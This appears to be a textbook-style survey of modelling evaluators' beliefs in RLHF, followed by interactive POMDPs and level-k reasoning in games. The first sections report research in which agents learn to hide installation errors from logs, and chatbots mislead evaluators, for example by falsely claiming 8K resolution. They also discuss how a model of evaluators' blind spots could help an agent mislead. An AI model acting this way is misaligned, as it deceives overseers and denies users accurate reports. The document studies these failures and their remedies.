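Many AI systems learn what people want from people's judgements of their work. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers have used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, evaluators compare two pieces of an AI system's behaviour and pick the better one. A learning program finds a reward function that would explain their choices, and the developers then train the system to earn as much of that reward as possible. The usual model of the evaluator is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options:

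$$P(\vec{s} \succ \vec{s}\,') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[G(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s}\,')]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\vec{s}$ and $\vec{s}\,'$ are two sequences of events, and $G$ is the *return*, the total reward of a sequence. The learner infers returns from the evaluator's choices. At $\beta = 1$, if the evaluator picks one sequence 90% of the time, that sequence's return must be about 2.2 higher than the other's. With enough comparisons, the learner can work out every difference in return. Only a constant added to all returns remains unknown, and it doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

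All of this assumes that the evaluator knows what happened in both sequences, but often they don't. Someone rating a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages it drew on, and few people will read thousands of lines of log output to check a programming agent's work.

### Rating the log instead of the events

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop this assumption. Their evaluator sees only observations $\vec{o}$ and forms a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$, which gives a probability to each sequence of events that might lie behind them. The evaluator then compares expected returns under that belief:

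$$P(\vec{o} \succ \vec{o}\,') = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\Big[\sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\,G(\vec{s}) - \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o}\,')\,G(\vec{s})\Big]\Big)$$

Ordinary RLHF doesn't model the evaluator's belief and treats each choice as a judgment of what actually happened. It therefore learns how good events look to the evaluator, which Lang and colleagues call $G_{\text{obs}}$, and trains the agent to maximize it.

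In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6 points, because the evaluator dislikes it a little more than an open one.

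Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5 points, but the evaluator, seeing the short log, expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A success is worth 11 points with or without error messages. Hiding errors is therefore worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 points on average, but the evaluator values it at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Logging errors openly is worth 3.5 points, which the evaluator estimates correctly, so RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors.

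An evaluator who is more than five-sixths sure that a short log conceals a failure would prevent this, because they would rate a short log below one that shows a failure. But such suspicion is harmful when CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, which produces the short log. An evaluator who is 90% sure that short logs conceal failures will rate that log very badly. RLHF then trains the agent to attempt the CUDA installation with full logging, even though it will probably fail, because a visible failure gets a higher rating than a short log.

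| What the agent does after the drivers | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, logs errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.86 |

The bold figures are the highest in each column except the third, where the best choice is to stop and take 1 point.

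Lang and colleagues name the two failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. They define them using the evaluator's average overestimate of the agent's return ($\bar{E}^+$) and average underestimate ($\bar{E}^-$). Compared with the best policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it raises $\bar{E}^+$ and looks better to the evaluator, and overjustification if it lowers $\bar{E}^-$ but is actually worse. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail. The advisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

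They also prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and RLHF prefers a policy that is not really the best over one that is, at least one of these failures must occur. The reason is simple. Write $J$ for a policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for how good it looks. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

If a worse policy looks better than another, people must be overestimating it more or underestimating it less. In the table, hiding errors has a true score of 3 but is overestimated by 1.5, so it appears to score 4.5. Stopping has a true score of 1 but is underestimated by 5.4, so it appears to score −4.4.

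"Deceptive" here doesn't imply intention. The agent doesn't need to know that an evaluator exists, because training reinforces whatever gets good ratings. The gap would close if the evaluator knew exactly which policy the agent follows and reasoned perfectly. An evaluator who knew that this agent always suppresses errors would interpret a short log as a failure and value the policy at its true 3 points.

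The installation example is tiny and its evaluator is simulated, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports similar evidence with people. Language models were trained on question answering and programming, and human evaluators judged their output. Training on an imperfect reward taught the models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When the reward measured correctness directly, correctness improved, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The rate at which people approved wrong answers also grew much less than under the imperfect reward. This suggests that the imperfect reward was responsible for the misleading answers, and that they weren't simply a result of better models being more convincing.

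### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs, it can use the belief-based formula to interpret the evaluator's choices. It then has a level-1 model of them.

This does not always reveal what the evaluator wants. Lang and colleagues show that a return function $\tilde{G}$ fits all the feedback exactly when

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ averages to zero under every belief the evaluator might form. $G'$ must also be a return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. They call the set of all such $G'$ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the learner can recover the true return up to a constant. This is a much narrower problem than Armstrong and Mindermann's, because the learner already knows how the evaluator's beliefs and goals lead to choices.

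The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The learner can therefore infer only the average value of the two cases from the feedback. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, the learner could add 100 points to its estimated value of success with suppressed messages, subtract 100 from its estimate for success without suppression, and still predict every choice correctly. Training an agent on these estimates would strongly reward it for hiding errors, even though the learner knows exactly what the evaluator believes.

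Sometimes the learner can work out the values of two events even though they produce the same log. In another example, an agent installs the programming language Python and then perhaps NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy installs silently by default, so a log that mentions only Python could mean that the agent stopped there or that it also installed NumPy successfully. Rewards belong to individual states, and the evaluator can recognise the other sequences, including a failed installation, so the learner can use the values of those sequences to work out the value of stopping after Python. It can then subtract that value, with the right weights, from the evaluator's judgement of the ambiguous log to get the value of the silent success.

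Lang and colleagues simulated both examples, with two settings each. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A learner given the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs found it in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the CUDA example with even odds, it still hid errors. Ambiguity remained in the other CUDA setting too, and they attribute the learner's success there to luck.

Nobody will know a real evaluator's beliefs exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return if there is no ambiguity. When there is ambiguity, several return functions fit the feedback, and the learner needs another basis for choosing among them. In one of their examples, some of these functions lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF, which doesn't model the evaluator's beliefs at all.

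### Beliefs about features

People don't really assign probabilities to whole sequences of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security hole. If $R_\omega$ is how much the evaluator likes feature $\omega$, then

$$G(\vec{s}) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\vec{s})\,R_\omega, \qquad G_O(\vec{o}) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(\vec{o})\,R_\omega$$

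where $\lambda_\omega$ is how strongly the feature is really present and $\epsilon_\omega$ is how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present. $G_O$ is the rating the evaluator gives. This version also covers people who see everything but misunderstand it. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré describe, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. A learner that knows about this mistake can credit the praise to grasping, and reward real grasping from then on.

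The same idea works for code review. Suppose an evaluator gives a valid program 1 point without noticing its security hole. If they never notice security holes, their ratings contain no information about how much they dislike them, and a learner could even conclude that they like them. Now suppose the evaluator notices a hole in another valid program and gives it −9. Their beliefs about the two programs differ only in the hole, so the hole must be worth −10. The learner can now correct the first program's rating from 1 to −9, even though the evaluator never discovered their mistake.

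Lang and Forré generalise this into a condition that guarantees recovery. The true features of every possible sequence must be a weighted sum of feature combinations, each of which the evaluator believes in for some observation. So evaluators must recognise every kind of flaw that can occur at least sometimes, but not necessarily every time. Background knowledge can also remove ambiguity. In one example, an evaluator watches only from below as a hand presses a button, so some positions look the same as their mirror images. The learner can recover the reward once it assumes that mirror images are worth the same.

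The learner doesn't need the exact list of features the evaluator uses either. It can use a richer model, provided this model can express everything the evaluator's true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model. The learner would fit a linear reward to the AI's activity when the AI reads what the evaluator saw, then apply that reward to its activity when it reads the full record.

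For this to work, the model has to interpret the evidence with the same blind spots as the evaluator. If the evaluator lacks some information, it may be enough to withhold it from the model too. If the evaluator sees the information but doesn't understand it, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they report no experiments.

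Evaluators also have beliefs about what will happen next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may drive off the edge if it is a mediocre driver. When Dandekar and colleagues primed study participants to change their beliefs about an agent's abilities, the participants' preferences changed significantly. Modelling such an evaluator takes one more level, because the evaluator is predicting the agent. It may be easier to tell evaluators how capable the agent is.

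### Could the same model help to mislead people?

An agent seeking high ratings could use a model of which flaws evaluators overlook to find flaws that would go unpunished. It could use the evaluator's beliefs to compute the apparent values in the CUDA table and pick the highest. If Lang and Forré's proposal worked, it would produce a detailed simulation of people's blind spots, which would be useful to such an agent.

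One reply is that agents can learn to mislead without any such model, as the CUDA agent does, so refusing to build belief models would not solve the original problem. This reply is good but incomplete, because an explicit model could still help an agent mislead people in situations its training never covered.

A better reply is that the danger depends on what the agent is rewarded for. Lang and colleagues use the belief model to interpret feedback, then train the agent on the return they infer. If the inference is right, hiding errors earns 3 points and logging them earns 3.5, so the agent has no reason to hide them. But this protection can fail if the inference is wrong. In the simulation where ambiguity misled the learner, the agent hid its errors even though the learner had a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

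Another approach is to make ratings depend less on beliefs that the AI system can influence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers who could not see the full product details. When customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell, eventually below zero. One chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when neither did. In another version, a separate simulation showed customers the outcome of their purchase before they rated the advice. The chatbot's claims could not change that outcome, so false promises no longer raised its ratings, and both satisfaction and real value rose. Both also improved in an online study with human participants.

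This helps only with flaws that the simulated outcome reveals. A customer soon finds out that a television isn't 8K, but a security hole could go unnoticed for years. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings based on partial information with some expensive ones based on the full record. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that someone has to specify the possible beliefs in a belief model by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks. They instead train a monitor to look for deception in everything the agent did.

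The objection also applies to an older idea, in which an AI system infers a person's goals while working with them. Alan Fern, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues developed early versions of what researchers now call *assistance games*. A person and an assistant share one reward function, but the assistant doesn't know it at first and has to learn it from what the person does. Some researchers prefer this to RLHF because, as *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) explains, a single policy handles learning and acting, which can lead the assistant to teach the person or to seek information about what they want. Early work dealt with around ten or fewer possible values for the unknown part of the reward, while the environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about $10^{400}$ possible goals.

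*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant can have an incentive to interfere with what a person observes, even when the two share a goal. In its setting, the person and the assistant may each see only part of the world. Lang and Forré point out that this analysis assumes the person forms rational beliefs. It therefore covers assistants that leave a person more uncertain, but not yet those that leave a person with a false belief.

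## Planning with a model of another mind: the interactive POMDP

A learner that knows what an evaluator believed can use this to interpret the evaluator's ratings. An agent that acts alongside others also needs to predict what they will do next so that it can choose its own actions well. The interactive POMDP formalizes how to do this over a series of moves. It grew out of a simpler method for making one decision at a time.

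### Nested payoff tables

*A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 1995) formalizes the *Recursive Modeling Method*, in which an agent starts with a table of its own payoffs for every combination of actions. To choose an action, it has to know how likely the others are to take each of theirs, so it writes down the payoff table it thinks each of them is using. The others may be modelling the agent in turn, so it nests more tables inside those. If the agent isn't sure which table another agent has, it includes several and gives each a probability.

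When the agent runs out of information, it stops nesting and uses a *no-information model*, which gives every action equal probability. A branch can also end in a subintentional model. For example, if the other "agent" might be a piece of furniture, this model predicts that it will stay put. The agent then works from the innermost tables outwards, using the best action in each table to predict behaviour in the table around it.

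Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee give the example of two robots, R1 and R2, surveying a hazardous site. Each can make one observation, from a low point P1 or a high point P2, or stay where it is. The view from P1 is worth 2 points and the view from P2 is worth 4. Both robots benefit from whatever either one sees, but a second look from the same place adds nothing. Each robot loses points only for its own travel. R1 loses 1 point for going to P1 and 2 for going to P2, while R2 loses 2 points for going to P1 and 1 for going to P2. Trees stand between R2 and P2, and R1 thinks there is only a 10% chance that R2 can see P2.

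R1 doesn't know what R2 expects it to do, so it assumes that R2 considers all of R1's options equally likely. If R2 can't see P2, it chooses between going to P1, which always nets 0, and staying put, which earns 2 points if R1 goes to P1 and nothing otherwise. Staying put is worth 1 point on average, so R2 stays. If R2 can see P2, going there is worth about 3.7 points on average, more than either alternative. R1 therefore predicts that R2 will stay put with probability 0.9 and go to P2 with probability 0.1. The last column of the table shows R1's expected payoffs under these probabilities.

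| R1's action | R2 goes to P1 | R2 goes to P2 | R2 stays put | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to P1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Goes to P2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | **2.0** |
| Stays put | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |

R1 goes to P2 because R2 probably won't. R1 would choose P1 if it thought the chance of R2 seeing P2 was more than one in four.

Gmytrasiewicz (2002), in *On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory*, reports a test of the method in simulated air defence. Two defence units, each with three interceptors, faced six incoming missiles, so they did best by firing at different ones. Over 100 runs, pairs of agents using the method did better than both pairs of people and pairs of agents that chose targets without modelling their partner. The people did about as well as the agents without models. Some people chose the three missiles furthest to the left or right, which duplicated effort when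 the missiles came in through the middle. The participants were engineering and computer science students, and Gmytrasiewicz expects that trained specialists would have done better.

The method treats each decision separately. Later versions used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each model after seeing what the other agents did. But these versions still did not plan several moves ahead or track how new evidence changed another agent's beliefs.

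### A state that includes another agent

In the tiger game for one player, the hidden state is the tiger's location. In an I-POMDP, the hidden state also includes a model of the other agent. For an agent $i$ dealing with an agent $j$, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi keep the six parts of a POMDP but replace the set of states with

$$IS_i = S \times M_j$$

$S$ is the set of physical states and $M_j$ is the set of possible models of $j$. An *interactive state* is a pair of one physical state and one model of $j$. $A$ is the set of joint actions $a = (a_i, a_j)$, so the next physical state, $i$'s observation and $i$'s reward can all depend on what both agents do. The reward can also depend on $j$'s model, since $i$ might want $j$ to be well informed for $j$'s own sake, but it usually depends only on the physical state and the joint action. With more than two agents, the interactive state includes a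 model of each of the others.

An intentional model of $j$ is a type, $\theta_j = \langle b_j, \hat{\theta}_j \rangle$, where $b_j$ is $j$'s belief and $\hat{\theta}_j$ is its frame. Separating the two is useful because only the belief changes during the interaction. Agent $i$ may still be unsure which frame $j$ has. For instance, it may not know how well $j$ hears or how much $j$ wants the prize.

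Since $j$'s belief may cover models of $i$, which contain beliefs about $j$, the definition threatens to go round in a circle. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi avoid this by building the models up from the bottom:

$$
\begin{aligned}
IS_{i,0} &= S, & M_{j,0} &= \Theta_{j,0} \cup SM_j \\
IS_{i,1} &= S \times M_{j,0}, & M_{j,1} &= \Theta_{j,1} \cup M_{j,0} \\
&\;\;\vdots & &\;\;\vdots \\
IS_{i,l} &= S \times M_{j,l-1}, & M_{j,l} &= \Theta_{j,l} \cup M_{j,l-1}
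\end{aligned}
$$

$SM_j$ is the set of subintentional models of $j$, and $\Theta_{j,l}$ is the set of types whose beliefs are probability distributions over $IS_{j,l}$. Each level's set of models includes the set for the level below, so a level-2 agent can be unsure whether the other agent is level 1 or level 0. With infinite nesting, no program could in general find the exact answer. Limiting the number of levels makes the calculation finite, though each added level multiplies the work.

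Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add two assumptions about the agents' autonomy. *Model non-manipulability* means that $i$'s actions can't directly change $j$'s model. *Model non-observability* means that $i$ can't directly observe that model. Anne can still change what Sally believes indirectly, by moving the marble while Sally watches. She can also turn off the light so that Sally can't watch, as long as the physical state includes whether the light is on. Anne has to infer what Sally believes from what she can see and hear. The second assumption would fail for two computer programs that could read each other's code.

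### Updating a belief about a believer

After each move, $i$ has to revise its beliefs about both the world and $j$. It may not have seen what $j$ did. The observers in the food-truck experiments watched every step the student took, but $i$ may have to infer $j$'s action from its effects. The update has four steps:

1. For each possible model of $j$, work out what $j$ would have done.
2. Use both agents' actions to predict the new physical state.
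3. Predict what $j$ observed in that state and how its belief changed as a result.
4. Correct these predictions using $i$'s own observation.

In symbols, when the models are intentional,

$$b_i'(s', \theta_j') = \beta \sum_{s,\,\theta_j} b_i(s, \theta_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)\, T_i(s' \mid s, a)\, O_i(o_i \mid s', a) \sum_{o_j} O_j(o_j \mid s', a)\, \tau(b_j, a_j, o_j, b_j')$$

The first sum runs over the old interactive states in which $j$ has the same frame as in $\theta_j'$. $\Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)$ covers step 1, dividing the probability equally among the actions that are best for that type and giving the others zero. $T_i$ covers step 2. The last sum covers step 3. In it, $O_j$ gives the probability of each thing $j$ might have observed, and $\tau$ is 1 if that observation would have turned $j$'s old belief into $b_j'$ and 0 otherwise. $O_i$ and the rescaling constant $\beta$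 cover step 4. If the model is subintentional, $i$ just adds $j$'s new observation to the model's record of past observations.

Steps 1 and 3 make this update much more work than the POMDP update. In step 1, $i$ has to solve $j$'s planning problem, and in step 3, $i$ has to carry out $j$'s belief update for each observation $j$ might have received.

### Two players and one tiger

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi apply this to a tiger game for two players. The payoffs (10, −100 and −1) and the 85% accuracy of growls are the same as in the one-player game. Neither player's choice directly affects the other's payoff, but if either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. A player who listens can also hear what the other player is doing. If $j$ opens a door, $i$ hears a creak from that side with probability 0.9. If $j$ listens, $i$ hears no creak with probability 0.9. In each case, the other two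 possibilities each have probability 0.05.

Suppose both players start from even odds and $i$ knows this about $j$. Opening a door at even odds is worth −45 points, so $i$ is certain that $j$ will listen. If $i$ listens too, the tiger stays where it is. Player $j$ then hears a growl from the left or the right, and its belief in "tiger on the left" becomes 0.85 or 0.15. The table gives $i$'s probability for each of the four combinations of tiger position and $j$'s belief, first as a prediction and then after $i$ has heard a growl from the left and no creak.

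| Tiger | $j$'s belief in "left" | Predicted | After $i$'s observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The first prediction is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, the chance that the tiger is on the left and $j$ hears it correctly. $i$ then corrects the predictions by multiplying the "left" rows by 0.85 and the "right" rows by 0.15, its chances of hearing a left growl in each case. The results add up to 0.5, so $i$ doubles them so that they sum to 1. The silence makes no difference, since $i$ was already certain that $j$ would listen.

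Adding up the rows shows that $i$ is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, but only 74.5% sure that $j$ leans left too, because $j$ may have misheard. In the second row, the tiger is on the left but $j$ leans right, a false belief like Sally's. The third row's probability is so low because it requires both players to have misheard.

At 0.85 or 0.15, $j$ still isn't sure enough to open a door, so $i$ knows that $j$ will listen again. If $i$ hears another growl from the left, it becomes about 97% sure that the tiger is there, as it would if it were playing alone. It therefore avoids the loss that comes from treating $j$ as noise.

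Agent $i$ can also use the model to predict what $j$ will do. After that second growl, the probability that $j$ has also heard two growls from the left is about 0.70. As a level-0 agent, $j$ treats $i$ as noise, so two growls make it only about 95.3% sure. With one move left, $j$ needs only 90% to open the right door, so it would open it. With three moves left, the threshold is about 95.5%, so $j$ would wait. To predict $j$'s action, $i$ therefore has to know both what $j$ believes and how many moves $j$ thinks are left.

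Often $i$ doesn't know $j$'s initial belief. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi represent this by having $i$ treat all of $j$'s possible beliefs as equally likely, which plots as a flat line. After one round of a three-round game, the line breaks into segments. If $j$ listened and heard a growl from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left must now be above 0.472. If it heard a growl from the right, that belief must be below 0.528. Beliefs between these two values could follow either growl, so they get extra probability. If $j$ opened a door instead, it no longer knows where the tiger is, and its belief returns to 0.5. Exact curves like these soon become hard to compute, but sampling can approximate them. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) averages ten runs of 5,000 samples each, and its curves peak in the same places as the exact ones.

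### What the model is worth

To choose an action, $i$ adds up what it expects to earn now and later, as in a POMDP:

$$U(\theta_i) = \max_{a_i} \Big[ \sum_{is} b_i(is)\, ER_i(is, a_i) + \gamma \sum_{o_i} \Pr(o_i \mid a_i, b_i)\, U(\langle b_i', \hat{\theta}_i \rangle) \Big]$$

Here $is$ denotes an interactive state, and $ER_i$ is $i$'s reward in that state, averaged over $j$'s possible actions using the probabilities given by the model of $j$ in that state. Agent $i$ chooses a best response to its forecast of $j$. Because the second term covers later moves, $i$ may also act now to learn more about $j or to change what $j$ will see.

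Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that several useful properties of POMDPs also hold for interactive POMDPs. The current belief still summarises everything useful in $i$'s history. For any finite level, $i$ can still find the values by starting with a guess and applying the equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge on a single answer. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and every reward is between −100 and 100 points, 66 passes starting from zero bring every estimate to within 1 point of the correct value.

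The value function also keeps the shape it has in a POMDP. The expected value of a fixed plan is an average weighted by the belief, so its graph is a straight line. The value of a belief is the expected value of the best plan for it, so the value function follows whichever line is highest at that belief. A planner can therefore store the lines instead of a separate value for every belief. This helps less than it does in a POMDP, because $j$ could hold infinitely many different beliefs and each line has to assign a value to all of them.

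Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi then compare a level-1 player with one that treats $j$ as noise, when neither knows $j$'s initial belief. With one move left, the two do equally well. This is because a level-0 player with one move left opens a door only if it is more than 90% sure. If all of $j$'s possible beliefs are equally likely, $j$ therefore opens each door with probability 0.1, the same probability that the simpler player assumes.

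With two moves left, the level-1 player expects to earn more, because it knows that $j$ is more cautious when another move remains. With three moves left, the advantage grows, because it can also follow $j$'s changing beliefs. The table shows how this affects its predictions of $j$'s actions.

| Prediction | Opens left door | Listens | Opens right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, on every move | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
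| Level-1 model, first of three moves | 0.045 | 0.91 | 0.045 |
| Level-1 model, second of three moves | 0.009 | 0.966 | 0.025 |

The last row assumes that $i$ has just heard a growl from the left and no creak. Player $j$ probably heard the left growl too, so if $j$ opens a door, it is more likely to open the right-hand one.

Creaks also affect whether $i$ should open a door. Suppose $i$ starts a three-move game 85% sure that the tiger is on the right, listens, and hears a growl from the left. Without a creak, the growl leaves $i$ at about even odds. A second growl from the left then makes $i$ only about 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, so it shouldn't open a door. But if $i$ heard a creak with the first growl, the probability that $j$ opened a door and moved the tiger rises from 9% to about 65%. The initial belief then counts for much less, and a second growl from the left makes $i$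 about 94% sure that the tiger is on the left, so it can open the right door.

These comparisons show what each player expects to earn if its own model is correct. In this example, $i$ knows $j$'s payoffs, its hearing, how far ahead it plans, and everything else about it except its beliefs. An agent that is wrong about any of these may earn less than it expects, and could do worse than one that treats $j$ as noise.

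### Best response or equilibrium

Game theorists usually approach such problems through *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The theorist solves all the players' problems together, like simultaneous equations. Gmytrasiewicz, quoting the game theorist Roger Myerson, contrasts this with the approach behind the I-POMDP, in which a player first predicts what the others will do and then solves its own problem.

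Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi have two complaints about using equilibrium to decide what to do. One is that a game may have several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them. If both robots at the hazardous site know all the payoffs and can see both points, R1 could go to P1 and R2 to P2, or the other way round. Gmytrasiewicz counts these two equilibria, but the payoffs in the table allow a third, because R2 does just as well by staying put once R1 goes to P2. The economist Ken Binmore compares picking one equilibrium to picking the "right" root of a quadratic equation without knowing what problem the equation came from.

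The other complaint is that an equilibrium doesn't specify what a player should do if the others depart from it. The usual justification for expecting them to keep to it assumes *common knowledge* of the game and of the players' rationality, meaning that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. R1 can't assume this if R2 may not know that P2 exists. The I-POMDP's types come from game theorists' models of players with private information, but the standard versions of those models still nest beliefs without limit.

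*Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* defends equilibrium against Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey's earlier proposal that players should rely on their own probabilities for what others will do. It argues that this ignores important information, that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. It adds that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality.

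This is a good objection to shallow models in particular. R1 is rational, yet it assumes that R2 expects it to act at random. If R2 can see P2 and works out that R1 is going there, R2 will do better to go elsewhere or stay put, contrary to R1's prediction. The mistake is harmless here because P2 is still R1's best choice, but in other games it could lead R1 to choose badly. Deeper nesting would include some of the information that the shallow model leaves out.

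The second half of the objection concerns a gap in the I-POMDP, which specifies how to revise beliefs about another agent but not which beliefs to start with. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi list the choice of starting probabilities as a problem for further research. Game theory is one possible source, and an agent could use it without assuming that everyone will play an equilibrium. The I-POMDP has the advantage of always recommending an action to an agent that has to act when it meets a stranger, but the recommendation is only as good as the agent's starting beliefs.

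The problem of multiple equilibria also arises when AI systems work with people. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies it in a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks must make one of three salads without talking. Each salad needs an ingredient from both cooks, so they have to choose the same salad. Agents that train together often develop habits that work only with each other. Training with a variety of fixed partners avoids this, but it doesn't prepare an agent for people, who adapt to the agent while it is adapting to them.

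Biswas and colleagues therefore describe the task as a level-2 I-POMDP, in which the robot models a person who is modelling the robot. Since an exact solution is infeasible, they train agents in stages. They begin with simple, hand-designed level-0 policies that never change, then train several level-1 partners to adapt to those policies. Finally, they train the robot with these partners, without telling it which one it has. The partners no longer learn at this stage, so they and the robot can't develop a private code.

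In a study with 25 people, the resulting agent completed the task more often than agents trained by existing methods, and participants found it more responsive. It also learned when to wait and when to take the lead. A neural network condenses the history of the game into a set of numbers, which the agent uses to choose its actions, but the agent doesn't carry out the I-POMDP's belief update. The results are good evidence for training with partners who adapt, but they don't establish that the agent represents what its partner believes. Biswas and colleagues also acknowledge that people may adapt without reasoning about the other player's reasoning.

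## Adding levels: beliefs about beliefs in games

A robot that models a person who is modelling the robot already has beliefs about beliefs, and more levels can always be added. Games like *Overcooked* make it hard to tell how many levels people use, because very different reasoning can produce the same result. Behavioural game theorists therefore use games in which each extra level leads to a different choice.

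### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the best known of these games, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0. Two-thirds of the average can't be more than 66.7, so nobody has a reason to guess higher. If everyone sees this, two-thirds of the average can't be more than 44.4, and the same argument repeats down to 0.

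Level-k theory stops the argument after a few steps. Level-0 players guess at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player best-responds to them with 33.3, a level-2 player best-responds to that with 22.2, and a level-3 player names 14.8. Ignoring the small effect of a player's own guess on the average, the rule is

$$x_k = \tfrac{2}{3}\,x_{k-1} = 50\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels. They assume that the share of players at level $k$ follows a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter $\tau$, the average number of steps:

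$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

Under this formula, each level is $\tau/k$ times as common as the one below, so deep thinkers soon become rare. A level-k player knows the relative shares of the levels below but overlooks everyone at level $k$ or higher. The player's belief about the share of level-$h$ opponents, and the guess that follows from it, are

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}, \qquad x_k = \tfrac{2}{3}\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} g_k(h)\,x_h$$

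If $\tau$ is 1.5, there are three level-1 players for every two at level 0. A level-2 player therefore expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Their average guess would be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the level-2 player names two-thirds of that, 26.7.

| Level | Share of players ($\tau$ = 1.5) | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
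| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

As players reason at higher levels, the guesses in the level-k column approach 0, while those in the cognitive hierarchy column level off at about 22.3. That is two-thirds of 33.5, the average guess of this whole population, so the deepest thinkers in the cognitive hierarchy guess almost correctly. A very deep level-k player in the same population would lose by guessing close to 0.

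The difference matters even more in a game in which firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market. Entering pays 1 if the share of firms that enter is no higher than the demand $d$, and 0 if it is higher. Staying out pays 0.5. Half of the level-0 firms enter, so level-1 firms enter whenever demand is above a half. A level-2 firm that expects only level-1 rivals does the opposite, and the choice keeps reversing with each further level. In the cognitive hierarchy with $\tau$ = 1.5, a level-2 firm expects 20% of the others to enter when demand is below a half and 80% when it is above. It enters if demand is between 0.2 and 0.5 or above 0.8, which makes up some of the shortfall left by lower-level firms. Total entry then rises with demand almost as it does in equilibrium. Real players also come close to equilibrium without talking to one another, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman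 said looked like magic.

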